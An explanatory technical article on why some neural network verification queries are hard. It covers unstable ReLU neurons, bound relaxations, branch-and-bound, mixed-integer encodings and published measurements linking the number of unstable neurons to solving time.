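# What makes a neural network verification query hard: unstable neurons and solving time in practice

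## Verification queries, branch-and-bound and unstable neurons

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network meets a stated requirement on every input in some region, or finding an input in that region that violates the requirement. Testing can reveal faults but cannot rule them out, because it covers only a finite sample of the infinitely many inputs a proof covers. Much of the interest in such proofs comes from image classifiers, which can change their answer when someone alters a picture too slightly for people to notice. Another common subject is ACAS Xu, a family of small networks for airborne collision avoidance.

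Verification time varies widely, and network size predicts it poorly. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, verified properties of image classifiers with more than 100,000 neurons on a modest eight-processor machine. Swisa and Katz (2025), in *Learning to Split*, allowed an hour for each query on ACAS Xu networks, which have only 300 hidden neurons, and some queries still timed out. The two groups used different programs and machines and checked different requirements, so this comparison alone is weak evidence. To explain the difference, we need to look at what a verifier does with individual neurons.

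### Networks and queries

A feed-forward network is a stack of layers. In his lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), Bollig defines a layer by a weight matrix, a bias vector and an activation function. The layer multiplies its input vector by the matrix, adds the bias and applies the function. In a ReLU network, the hidden layers use the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which acts on each neuron separately. The value z that a neuron computes before this step is its pre-activation. A neuron is in its active phase if z is positive, and outputs z. It is in its inactive phase if z is negative, and outputs zero. Either description fits when z = 0.

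An input's activation pattern is the list of all neurons' phases at that input. The network applies the same weighted sums to all inputs with the same pattern, so on those inputs it is a single affine function (a linear function plus a constant). A ReLU network is therefore made of affine pieces that meet where some neuron changes phase.

A verification query consists of one network, one input region and one output property. Researchers have mostly studied local robustness, where the region contains every input whose coordinates each differ by at most ε, the perturbation radius, from those of a given input, such as a photograph with a known label. The property is that the label stays the same throughout the region. A classifier picks the class with the highest score, so the property holds if the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, is positive over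 the whole region.

Other properties can be put in the same form. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, show that a few extra layers can turn any Boolean combination of linear inequalities on the outputs into a single output that has to stay positive. If the minimum of that output over the region is positive, the property holds, and if it is negative, the input that produces it is a counterexample. Some researchers phrase the query as a search for violations, so "SAT" (satisfiable) means a counterexample exists and "UNSAT" means the property holds.

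Given enough time, a complete verifier always either proves the property or returns a counterexample. An incomplete verifier reasons about a simplified description of the network and may finish without an answer. Tjeng and colleagues point out that a complete verifier with a time limit also resolves only some of its queries, though a longer limit lets it resolve more. A run that reaches its limit without an answer is called a timeout. The general problem is NP-hard, so nobody expects an algorithm that is fast on every query.

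### Bounding a neuron

Verifiers begin by computing bounds l and u on each neuron's pre-activation z that hold for every input in the region. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always active, and if u ≤ 0, it is always inactive. Such a neuron is stable, and the verifier can replace max(0, z) exactly with z or 0. In *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction*, Zhong, Wang and Khoo (2023) deleted the stably inactive neurons and merged the stably active ones before verification. The reduced networks had the same outputs on the region and, on average, 10.6 times fewer ReLU neurons. The difficulty comes from neurons with l < 0 < u, because the bounds don't determine whether they are active or inactive.

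The cheapest way to get bounds is interval arithmetic. Suppose a neuron computes z = b + Σ wⱼhⱼ, and each incoming value hⱼ lies between pⱼ and qⱼ. Then

l = b + Σ min(wⱼpⱼ, wⱼqⱼ)

u = b + Σ max(wⱼpⱼ, wⱼqⱼ)

The neuron's output lies between max(0, l) and max(0, u), and these bounds are the inputs to the same calculation in the next layer. In the first layer the result is exact, because the input coordinates vary independently. In deeper layers it is not exact, because the formula lets every incoming neuron take its worst value even when no single input produces all those values together. Plate, Hahn and colleagues (2025) observe in *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* that interval bounds typically grow exponentially with depth for this reason.

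A network with three neurons shows the effect. Let x lie in [−1, 1], let h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x), and let the third neuron have pre-activation z₃ = 1.5 − h₁ − h₂. Interval arithmetic places h₁ and h₂ in [0, 1] and therefore z₃ in [−0.5, 1.5], so all three neurons appear unstable. However, z₃ cannot reach −0.5, because h₁ and h₂ would both have to equal 1, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at once.

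A tighter method is the triangle relaxation, which Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, introduced. For a neuron with l < 0 < u, three linear constraints take the place of h = max(0, z):

h ≥ 0

h ≥ z

h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

On a plot of h against z, these constraints enclose a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). This is the smallest convex region that contains the graph of the ReLU between l and u. The triangle is tallest at z = 0, where its height is −lu/(u − l). The relaxation therefore adds little error for a neuron whose range barely crosses zero, but for one with the range [−1, 1] it allows outputs that are wrong by up to 0.5.

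Because every constraint is now linear, minimising the output of the relaxed network is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem solvable in polynomial time. The relaxed network can take every set of values the real one can, plus some it cannot, so its minimum is never above the true minimum. A positive minimum therefore proves the property, but a negative one is inconclusive because the values that produce it may not correspond to any real input.

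In the three-neuron network, the first two neurons have l = −1 and u = 1, so the third constraint gives h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding these cancels x and leaves h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1, hence z₃ ≥ 0.5. The third neuron is therefore active over the whole region, and only the first two still look unstable. The bound on z₃ improves only because the formulas keep x, which the interval calculation discarded after the first layer.

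Solving linear programs for every neuron is slow on large networks, so the leading verifiers approximate the triangle further. They replace its two lower sides with one line, h ≥ αz, where α is between 0 and 1, and substitute backwards through the layers until the bound depends only on the input. This method, called linear bound propagation, runs efficiently on graphics processors. α,β-CROWN, which won the field's annual competition, VNN-COMP, in 2025, relies on it, as Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) describe in *Clip-and-Verify*. On the three-neuron network, the method gives the same bound as the calculation above, z₃ ≥ 0.5, because that calculation used only the upper sides of the triangles.

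### The branch-and-bound loop

If the bounds do not decide a query, a complete verifier has to divide it. Bunel and colleagues showed that several complete verifiers with different origins were versions of branch-and-bound. The verifier keeps a list of subproblems, which at first holds only the original query. It takes one and computes a lower bound on the output. If the bound is positive, that subproblem is finished.

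Otherwise the verifier looks for a counterexample, usually with an attack, a heuristic search that changes the input step by step to reduce the margin. König (2025), in *Automated Machine Learning for Neural Network Verification*, describes projected gradient descent, a standard attack, as a search for the pixels with the most influence on the prediction. Checking a candidate takes only one run of the network, and a genuine counterexample ends the whole query. If the attack fails, the verifier splits the subproblem in two, adds both parts to the list and repeats. The proof is complete when the list is empty.

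As an example of this loop, suppose the small network has output y = ReLU(z₃) − 0.25, the property is y > 0, and the verifier uses only interval bounds. The initial bound, y ≥ −0.25, does not prove the property, and no attack can disprove it because the true minimum of y is 0.25. Suppose the verifier then splits on the first neuron. When that neuron is active, x lies in [0, 1], so the second neuron is inactive, z₃ = 1.5 − h₁ lies in [0.5, 1.5], and y ≥ 0.25. By symmetry, the inactive case gives the same bound, so the proof is complete after two subproblems.

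If the verifier splits on the third neuron first, the search ends with four subproblems instead of two, because both halves need another split. In the inactive half, y equals −0.25, and forward interval arithmetic does not show that no input reaches this half. In the active half, the bound is still only y ≥ −0.25. With the triangle relaxation, the verifier would not have split at all. Tighter bounds and better choices of neuron both shrink the search, but both add time to every step.

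The choice of which neuron to split matters far more on real networks, and Swisa and Katz warn that a poor choice can produce exponentially many subproblems. Verifiers therefore rank the candidates by a rule of thumb. One rule is to choose neurons whose bounds lie evenly around zero. Another, Bunel and colleagues' BaBSR, estimates how much each split would raise the lower bound and picks the one with the largest estimated improvement.

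A verifier can also split the input region by cutting the range of one coordinate in half. In the small network, cutting x at zero is the same as splitting on the first neuron. A smaller region allows tighter bounds in every layer, and this method works well when there are few inputs. Images have far too many coordinates for this, so *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026), like most recent work on image classifiers, splits neurons instead.

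Splitting a neuron adds the constraint z ≥ 0 to one part and z ≤ 0 to the other. *Closing the Loop* (2026) notes that basic bound propagation handles each neuron independently and cannot pass this constraint on to other neurons. α,β-CROWN addresses this with multipliers, the β in its name, that build the split constraints into the bound. The verifier adjusts these multipliers to make the bound as tight as possible.

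Even so, existing implementations usually compute the bounds on hidden neurons once, at the start, and reuse them in all subproblems, so loose initial bounds can slow the entire search. They probably reuse the bounds because recomputing them is slow. Zhou and colleagues report that, for a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, full recomputation can take 10 seconds per subproblem, against 0.3 seconds for the update they propose.

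Splitting on neurons must eventually end, because each split removes one neuron's relaxation error. Once the verifier has fixed every phase, each neuron satisfies either h = z with z ≥ 0, or h = 0 with z ≤ 0, and no triangle relaxations remain. The output is then an affine function of the input, and the phase conditions are linear inequalities on the input. If the input region is also defined by linear inequalities, as the ε-box is, the remaining problem is an exact linear program. If this program has no solution, no input in the region has that activation pattern. Otherwise, its minimum settles the property for that pattern. A network with N neurons has at most 2^N patterns, so the search is finite, but checking them all is impractical beyond a few dozen neurons. To succeed, the verifier must close most branches long before it has fixed every phase.

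Some verifiers leave this search to a general-purpose solver for mixed-integer programs, which are linear programs in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng and colleagues give each neuron with an open phase a variable a that is either 0 or 1, together with the constraints

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ ua, h ≤ z − l(1 − a)

Setting a = 1 forces h = z, and setting a = 0 forces h = 0. If a can take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints reduce to Ehlers's triangle. The solver runs its own branch-and-bound over these variables, which only unstable neurons need.

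### Truly and apparently unstable neurons

The third neuron in the example looked unstable with interval bounds but stable with the triangle relaxation, although the network and the region were the same. A neuron is truly unstable if it is active for some inputs in the region and inactive for others. It is apparently unstable if its computed bounds straddle zero. Valid bounds contain every value the neuron takes, so every truly unstable neuron is also apparently unstable, but a stable neuron can be apparently unstable too if its bounds are loose. The example network has two truly unstable neurons. Three neurons are apparently unstable with interval bounds, and two with the triangle relaxation.

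Papers use "unstable" in two senses. In *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) it means neurons that switch phase within the input set, and in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) it means neurons whose bounds straddle zero. Papers mostly report counts of the second kind because the first kind is hard to compute. Zhong and colleagues prove that deciding whether even a single neuron is stable is NP-hard. They attach one more ReLU to the output of a network, and whether that ReLU is stable depends on which signs the output can take. A mixed-integer solver can in principle find the exact range of every pre-activation, but *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* (2021) reports that this does not scale to large networks.

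The gap between the apparent and true counts of unstable neurons is therefore only partly known. Plate and colleagues compared interval bounds with linear-programming bounds on 1,080 small networks with two inputs and up to ten hidden layers. Linear programming roughly halved the width of the bounds and raised the share of neurons shown to be stable by 5.5 percentage points on average. Both methods give only apparent counts, so the true count of unstable neurons could be lower still.

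Badilla, Goycoolea and colleagues (2023) come closer to the true count in *Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks*. For 96 classifiers of handwritten digits, they computed both linear-programming and mixed-integer bounds, with up to an hour for each bound. On the last layer, the two were mostly very similar. The worst case was a network with ten hidden layers of 100 neurons, where the linear-programming bound was twice the mixed-integer one and the relative gap grew exponentially from layer to layer. Counts of unstable neurons from linear programming are thus probably fairly close to the true counts in shallow networks and less reliable in deep ones. Counts from interval bounds can be far off in either, and comparing counts between papers is of little use unless the papers used similar bounding methods.

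## How the number of unstable neurons drives solving time

Suppose U neurons still appear unstable after a verifier has computed its bounds. The phases of all the other neurons are known, so 2^U combinations of phases remain. Each combination takes one linear program, and the smallest of their minimums is the true minimum over the region. Settling the query therefore takes at most 2^U linear programs, however many neurons the network has.

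The number of unstable neurons, U, depends on the bounds as well as on the network. For the three-neuron example in the previous section, interval bounds leave eight combinations of active and inactive neurons, and the triangle relaxation leaves four. Some of these combinations may never occur in the input region, in which case the real number of cases is even smaller.

Branch-and-bound rarely solves all 2^U linear programs that are possible with U unstable neurons. If the verifier closes a branch after d splits, it avoids up to 2^(U−d) of them. Swisa and Katz give a small example in which fixing one neuron as inactive contradicts the violation the verifier is searching for, which ends half of the search. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) suggests that a network with 1,000 ReLUs, of which 100 need branching, is probably much easier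 to verify than one with 200 that all need it. The 2^U bound puts the two networks in the same order, but it is about 10^30 linear programs for the first and 10^60 for the second. Both are far too many to solve, so the bound can't be used to estimate actual running times.

### Relaxation error

Unstable neurons also slow a verifier down by loosening its bounds, since the triangle relaxation can be wrong by up to −lu/(u − l) for each of them. Take an output y = b + Σ wⱼhⱼ computed from the last hidden layer, and suppose that only this layer has unstable neurons. A neuron with a positive weight lowers y most when hⱼ is as small as possible, and there the triangle is exact. A neuron with a negative weight lowers y most when hⱼ is as large as possible, and there the triangle allows too much. The computed minimum can therefore fall below the true one by at most

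Σ |wⱼ| · (−lⱼuⱼ)/(uⱼ − lⱼ)

where the sum runs over the unstable neurons with negative weights. A hundred such neurons, each with range [−1, 1] and weight −0.1, could put the bound off by 5. Linear bound propagation can do worse, because its single lower line h ≥ αz adds error for the positive weights too.

In a deeper network, errors in one layer widen the bounds in the next, so more neurons there look unstable, and each adds its own error. When many neurons each contribute a little error, a single split removes only a small part of the total. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), which deals with properties that relate several inputs, describes this problem in a classifier of colour photographs. That network had far more unstable neurons than digit and traffic-sign classifiers of similar depth, and each split improved the bounds only slightly.

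The number of unstable neurons is a crude measure of a query's difficulty. A neuron whose range barely crosses zero, or whose output hardly affects the property, counts as much as one that greatly loosens the bound.

### Does time grow at least as fast as 2^U?

In an appendix to *Clip-and-Verify*, Zhou and colleagues state that any exact verifier that distinguishes the phases of neurons faces, in the worst case, at least on the order of 2^U subproblems, and that its running time grows accordingly. Their argument starts from an upper bound of 2^U on the number of activation patterns. This does not imply a lower bound on the number of subproblems, so the conclusion needs a separate proof.

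Some queries take far fewer than 2^U steps to solve, where U is the number of unstable neurons. Tjeng and colleagues verified a residual network (one in which some connections skip layers) with an average of 1,906 apparently unstable neurons, for which 2^U is about 10^573. Their solver needed an average of 41 linear programs per query in its search, and none for at least half of the queries.

The qualification "in the worst case" leaves a weaker claim, which is that some queries force some verifiers into an exponential search. That much is easy to show. Take n copies of the three-neuron network, each with its own input xᵢ in [−1, 1], and let the output be

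Y = 0.1 + Σ (ReLU(z₃,ᵢ) − 0.5)

In every copy the third neuron's true minimum is 0.5, so Y is at least 0.1 and the property Y > 0 holds. A verifier that uses only interval bounds can prove only that ReLU(z₃,ᵢ) ≥ 0 until it splits on the first or second neuron of copy i. A single unsplit copy lowers the bound on Y to −0.4, so the verifier can't close a branch until it has split every copy. With n copies, the inputs have 2^n possible sign combinations, and each ends in a different branch. With 30 copies there are 90 apparently unstable neurons and more than a billion branches.

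The triangle relaxation proves the same property without any split, because it gives z₃,ᵢ ≥ 0.5 in every copy. The exponential growth thus depends on both the query and the verifier. It arises when many neurons each add an error that is large enough to matter and that only a separate split can remove. Even in this example, the search grows as 2^(U/3). It would reach the full 2^U only if the bounds stayed inconclusive until the verifier had fixed every phase.

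The argument also does not cover queries for which an attack finds a counterexample before the first split, or verifiers that split the input region instead of the neurons.

### Measurements on five networks

Tjeng and colleagues published early measurements of how solving time relates to the number of unstable neurons. They verified five classifiers of handwritten digits at ε = 0.1, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, using a mixed-integer solver limited to 1,200 seconds per query. They computed bounds by interval arithmetic, then by linear programming for neurons whose phase was still undetermined.

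Three of the networks had certified training, which minimises a computed upper bound on the worst loss over each input region. The bound came from a linear program for two of them and, for the third, from a semidefinite program, a relaxation that takes more computation. The other two networks had adversarial training, which uses inputs altered by an attack. All figures in the table except the total number of neurons are averages over the test images.

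| Network | Training | Time (s) | Labels eliminated | Apparently unstable | Provably active | Provably inactive | Total neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional | Certified (linear) | 46.33 | 6.87 | 311.96 | 30,175.65 | 17,576.39 | 48,064 |
| Small convolutional | Certified (linear) | 3.52 | 6.57 | 121.18 | 1,552.52 | 3,130.30 | 4,804 |
| Small convolutional | Adversarial | 135.74 | 3.14 | 545.90 | 3,383.30 | 874.80 | 4,804 |
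| Two hidden layers of 200 | Adversarial | 3.69 | 4.77 | 55.21 | 87.31 | 257.48 | 400 |
| One hidden layer of 500 | Certified (semidefinite) | 312.43 | 0.00 | 297.66 | 73.85 | 128.50 | 500 |

The two small convolutional networks make the best comparison because they have the same architecture. The one with adversarial training had 4.5 times as many unstable neurons and took 39 times as long to verify. If time grew as 2^U, the 425 extra unstable neurons would have multiplied it by about 10^128.

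Across the whole table, networks with more unstable neurons did not always have longer solving times. The large convolutional network had 312 unstable neurons and took 46 seconds, while the network with a single hidden layer had 298 and took 312 seconds. The small adversarial network had 546 and took 136 seconds.

Part of the explanation is that total time includes both computing bounds and solving linear programs during the search. For the large convolutional network, the solver ran an average of only eight linear programs, and most queries needed none. Most of the 46 seconds therefore probably went on computing bounds for 48,064 neurons. For the single-layer network, the solver ran 4,641 linear programs on average and hit the time limit on 16 per cent of the images. Those stopped runs account for nearly 200 seconds of the 312-second average, which would have been higher without the limit.

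Solving time also depends on how many wrong labels the solver has to rule out. The solver can drop a wrong label if its highest possible score is below the lowest possible score of some other label. This removed about seven of the nine wrong digits on the large convolutional network. The single-layer network had nearly the same number of unstable neurons, but the solver could drop none of the wrong digits and had to rule out all nine. It is hard to treat this as a separate cause, however, because the same bounds determine both, and looser bounds leave more labels to rule out and make more neurons look unstable.

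Difficulty also depended on the verification method. The single-layer network had been trained using a semidefinite programming relaxation, and an incomplete verifier based on the same relaxation proved robustness for 372 images on which the mixed-integer solver had timed out.

Tjeng and colleagues concluded that solving time correlates more strongly with the number of unstable neurons and of remaining labels than with the total number of neurons. The table weakly supports this. The rank correlation with solving time (1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite ones) is 0.6 for unstable neurons, −0.7 for eliminated labels and about zero for total neurons. With only five networks, a correlation at least as far from zero as 0.6 would occur by chance about a third of the time.

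An appendix has figures for six more networks, including some for colour photographs. Including them raises the correlation between the number of unstable neurons and solving time to about 0.67, but also adds exceptions. The residual network mentioned above had by far the most unstable neurons of all eleven, yet took 15 seconds, less time than five of the others. This makes it look easier to verify than it is, because it misclassifies 73 per cent of the test images before any perturbation, and those queries are trivial to refute.

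### Making stable neurons unstable

Changing neurons' stability while holding the rest fixed shows the effect of unstable neurons more clearly than comparing networks that also differ in size, architecture and training. Tjeng and colleagues came close to this with their small certified network. They computed the neuron bounds over the whole space of valid images instead of the ε-box, then solved the original queries with those bounds. The function, regions and solver stayed the same, but the looser bounds left more neurons apparently unstable. The average solving time, excluding the time to compute bounds, rose from 0.08 to 56 seconds, and the average number of linear programs rose from 1.9 to 650. The looser bounds also widened the ranges of neurons that were already unstable, so the relaxation error increased along with the number of unstable neurons.

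In *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks*, Li and Nguyen (2025) alter the network instead. Their tool, ReluSplitter, takes an existing query and makes stable neurons unstable without retraining the network or changing what it computes. The new query therefore has the same correct answer as the old one.

An identity shows how such a change is possible. For any pre-activation z and any number t,

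z = t + ReLU(z − t) − ReLU(t − z)

Suppose z lies between 1 and 3 over the region, so the neuron is always active. With t = 2, the two new ReLUs have pre-activations between −1 and 1, so both are unstable. If their combined output replaces z as the input to the original neuron, the network's output stays the same on every input, including those outside the region. However, a verifier that relaxes the two new neurons separately can now misestimate z by up to 0.5, whereas before it made no error. The 2^U bound quadruples, although only two of the four new phase combinations can occur when z differs from t, because exactly one of the two ReLUs is then active.

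Li and Nguyen report that ReluSplitter makes existing benchmarks significantly harder for leading verifiers. They also proposed a set of ReluSplitter queries for the field's annual competition, because many existing benchmarks had become too easy or too hard to distinguish between modern verifiers. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), the set is based on four earlier benchmarks, including ACAS Xu and a group of digit classifiers. The modified queries get three times the time limit.

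This is stronger evidence than a correlation between networks. The old and new networks compute the same function, so properties of that function, such as the distance to the nearest counterexample, cannot explain the extra time. The comparison shows that additional unstable neurons can make a query harder, but not how much time each one adds, because a transformation like the one above also makes the network bigger, and an artificial pair of neurons may not behave like two that arose in training.

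### Stabilising neurons during the search

Conversely, a verifier can make unstable neurons stable without changing the network, because a neuron that is unstable over the whole region may be stable in part of it. Each split shrinks the part under consideration, which can fix the phases of neurons that the verifier has not yet split.

*Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (Duong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents VeriStable, a verifier built around this idea. At selected points in the search, VeriStable builds a mixed-integer model of the network with the phases fixed so far. An external solver then uses the model to tighten the bounds of up to 64 neurons that are still unstable, giving priority to those with a bound close to zero. A neuron that becomes stable needs no split in that branch or below it.

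The group tested VeriStable's features separately and together on 51 hard queries about digit classifiers, with a limit of 900 seconds per query. NeuralSAT, the verifier that VeriStable extends, solved 4. Adding only stabilisation raised this to 6, adding only parallel exploration of branches raised it to 14, and adding both raised it to 38. With a third feature, which restarts the search in a new order when it grows too large, VeriStable solved 48. With parallelism and restarts but no stabilisation, it solved 17.

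Stabilisation thus helped most in combination. The authors attribute this to its narrowing of the search tree, which lets a parallel search cover more of the tree. Stabilisation worked mainly near the start of the search, when each settled neuron removes the most branches.

The choice of queries exaggerates the benefit. Duong and colleagues discarded every query that either of two leading verifiers could solve within 200 seconds, then kept only those that at least one verifier, including VeriStable, eventually solved. Across six benchmarks, five of them from the competition, VeriStable proved 440 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 432.

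VeriStable's external solver is slow, and Zhou and colleagues designed Clip-and-Verify to get similar information more cheaply. Bound propagation already expresses each neuron's bounds as linear functions of the input, so a split on a neuron becomes a linear constraint on the input. Clip-and-Verify uses that constraint to tighten the bounds of other neurons. An example from their appendix has two inputs, x₁ in [−1, 2] and x₂ in [−2, 1], and two neurons:

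z₁ = x₁ − 7x₂ + 6

z₂ = 5x₁ − x₂ − 7

Over the whole box, z₁ ranges from −2 to 22 and z₂ from −13 to 5, so both neurons are unstable. The verifier can split on the first neuron and consider the half where z₁ ≤ 0. Substituting for x₁ gives z₂ = 5z₁ + 34x₂ − 37. Since z₁ is at most 0 and x₂ is at most 1, z₂ is at most −3, so this one split makes both neurons inactive throughout this half.

The example's output is ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂), and the property is that it never falls below zero. In this half the output is exactly zero, so the branch closes. The other half contains a counterexample, because the output is −1 at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1.

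Choosing to add the constraint five times was the useful step. For a single constraint, Clip-and-Verify finds the best multiplier exactly by sorting one candidate value per input coordinate. With several constraints, it adjusts one multiplier at a time, which is approximate but still gives valid bounds. In a test on one ACAS Xu query, this was about 880 times faster than a commercial linear-programming solver that stopped after ten steps, with similar accuracy. A variant that needs less computation uses the constraints to shrink the input box, then recomputes all the neuron bounds over the smaller box.

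The full method reduced the number of subproblems more than it reduced solving time. Adding it to α,β-CROWN cut subproblems by 79 per cent on ACAS Xu, and total time on the verified queries fell from 281 to 169 seconds. On a benchmark of neural controllers, it cut subproblems by 96 per cent but time by only 27 per cent. On nn4sys, a benchmark of networks for computer systems, subproblems fell by half but time rose by 80 per cent. α,β-CROWN splits the input region on these three benchmarks, so the constraints come from output bounds that already prove part of a region.

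On image classifiers, where the verifier splits neurons, the method raised the number of verified properties from 119 to 126 on one benchmark and from 135 to 140 on another.

Zhou and colleagues also varied how many neurons the method tightens. On one classifier of colour photographs, the search took an average of 6,109 subproblems and 4.2 seconds per verified query without tightening. Tightening every unstable neuron reduced this to 1,882 subproblems but raised the time to 8.2 seconds. When the verifier tightened 20 neurons per layer, it needed 4,462 subproblems, took about as long as it had without tightening, and proved two more properties. Stabilising a neuron reduces solving time only if it saves more search time than it takes, so verifiers have to choose carefully which neurons to stabilise.

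### Different queries, different unstable neurons

Since stabilisation takes a lot of computation, it would help if a verifier could reuse results from one query in the next. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) studies when this works. In proof sharing, a verifier stores a template, a set of ranges for the neurons of one layer from which it has already proved the property. If a new query's ranges in that layer all fit inside the template, the property follows and the verifier can skip the remaining layers. A template must contain the ranges of every query it covers, so any neuron unstable in one of those queries is also unstable in the template. If the queries have different unstable neurons, the template includes them all and may become too loose to prove the property.

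Das and colleagues tested this on networks with seven layers of 200 neurons, trained on digits or colour photographs using six training methods. For each network, they took 100 images and generated 1,000 queries per image. Each query let between 1 and 30 randomly chosen pixels take any value. They then measured the share of each layer's neurons that were stable in at least a given fraction of the queries.

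In the first layer, this share usually dropped quickly as the required fraction rose, so even queries about the same image had different unstable neurons. It dropped much less in later layers, where templates covered more queries. Templates also generally worked better on networks with certified training.

In the colour-photograph networks with standard or adversarial training, many early-layer neurons were stable across most queries, but few queries fitted the template because the ranges still differed too much between queries. Reusing templates at fixed layers slowed verification by up to 14 per cent where few queries matched. A method that first samples 200 queries and then decides where to use templates, if at all, was on average 1.13 times as fast as fixed reuse.

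The study used incomplete verifiers, so it does not measure the effect on branch-and-bound. It does imply that a list of unstable neurons from one query is an unreliable guide to which neurons will be unstable in the next, especially in the first layer. A verifier that chose its splits from such a list could waste splits on neurons that are already stable in the new region.

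## How many activation patterns an input region really contains

The 2^U bound counts every way to assign phases to U unstable neurons, but many of these combinations may never occur. The neurons all depend on the same input, so their phases are linked. In the three-neuron example, the first two pre-activations are x and −x, and only two of the eight combinations occur (ignoring x = 0, where both phases fit).

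### One hidden layer

In a network with one hidden layer and d inputs, a neuron changes phase where its weighted sum w·x + b equals zero, which is a line if d = 2, a plane if d = 3, and in general a hyperplane, a flat surface with d − 1 dimensions. The neurons' hyperplanes divide the input space into cells. Each cell has its own activation pattern, so the number of patterns equals the number of cells.

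Let R(n, d) be the largest number of cells that n hyperplanes can make in d dimensions, and add the hyperplanes one at a time. The first n − 1 hyperplanes cut the last one into at most R(n − 1, d − 1) pieces, because it has only d − 1 dimensions. Each piece divides one existing cell in two. Therefore

R(n, d) = R(n − 1, d) + R(n − 1, d − 1)

with R(0, d) = R(n, 0) = 1. Pascal's rule for binomial coefficients gives the solution

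R(n, d) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i neurons out of n. Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, credit this result to Zaslavsky (1975). The hyperplanes reach the maximum if they are in general position, which roughly means that shifting them slightly would not change the number of cells.

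For 20 neurons and two inputs, the formula gives 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 patterns, against 2^20 = 1,048,576 combinations. The gap narrows quickly as inputs are added. With five inputs the maximum is 21,700, and with ten it is 616,666, more than half of all combinations. Once d reaches n, the sum includes every binomial coefficient and equals 2^n, so the bound excludes nothing. A network in which neuron i computes xᵢ reaches this bound, because every combination of phases occurs around zero. Images of handwritten digits usually have 784 pixels, so for a hidden layer of 500 neurons the formula gives 2^500.

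Two refinements can lower the count. Hyperplanes that miss the input region do not cut it, so n can be the number of truly unstable neurons instead of the size of the layer. If the hyperplanes of these U unstable neurons are all different, the region contains at least U + 1 patterns, because each hyperplane divides at least one cell. Serra and colleagues also prove that the sum can stop at the rank of the weight matrix, which is the number of independent input directions that affect the layer. If 500 neurons depend on only two directions of a 784-pixel image, they produce at most 125,251 patterns.

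### Upper bounds for deeper networks

A second-layer neuron's pre-activation is affine within each first-layer cell, so its boundary is flat inside a cell but can bend where it enters another. One neuron can cut many cells, but within any one cell the n neurons of the next layer act as n hyperplanes and divide it into at most R(n, d) parts. Multiplying these maximums over the layers bounds the number of patterns in the whole network. For two inputs and two layers of ten neurons, the bound is 56 × 56 = 3,136, which is about 15 times the maximum for a single layer of 20 neurons but far below 2^20.

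Serra and colleagues tightened this product bound by tracking how many dimensions each layer's output can vary in. If only k neurons in a layer are active, its output can vary in at most k dimensions, and later layers cannot restore lost dimensions. Narrow layers near the input therefore lower the bound the most. They also counted the exact number of regions in small trained digit classifiers, each with 22 neurons split between two hidden layers. The counts varied with the layer widths in much the same way as the bound.

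With many inputs, depth lowers the maximum number of activation patterns. If there are at least as many inputs as neurons, N neurons in a single layer can produce all 2^N patterns, but N neurons split into several layers of equal width cannot. The deeper network's maximum still grows exponentially with N.

These bounds describe the most complicated network that an architecture allows. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) discusses one extreme case, a deep network by Telgarsky with a single input. It computes a sawtooth with 2^k teeth using only 3k + 4 neurons, so 64 neurons produce more than a million teeth. One hidden layer of 64 neurons could divide the same input line into at most 65 pieces. Most of the sawtooth structure disappeared when Hanin and Rolnick added a little random noise to the weights and biases, so such extremes seem to need finely tuned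 weights.

### Expected counts in random and trained networks

Hanin and Rolnick first estimated the number of activation patterns along a line through the input space. The pattern changes only where some neuron's pre-activation crosses zero. A neuron can cross many times only if its pre-activation repeatedly rises and falls through zero. This is unlikely with random biases and moderate gradients, so each neuron adds roughly a constant number of crossings. The expected number of regions on a segment is then proportional to its length times the number of neurons, regardless of depth.

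Their second paper extends the result to more dimensions. In it, Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, consider a network with N neurons, d inputs and random weights and biases. For a large enough cube in the input space, they prove that

expected patterns / volume ≤ (TN)^d / d!  if N ≥ d

expected patterns / volume ≤ 2^N  if N ≤ d

The theorem assumes that the weights have a continuous joint distribution, and that the biases do too once the weights are fixed. It also assumes that the gradient of each pre-activation has bounded moments, which excludes networks that often amplify small input changes enormously. The probability density of the biases must be bounded as well, so they cannot cluster too tightly around particular values. The constant T and the minimum size of the cube depend on these last two bounds. The theorem excludes shared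 weights and therefore convolutional networks, though Hanin and Rolnick expect a similar result for them.

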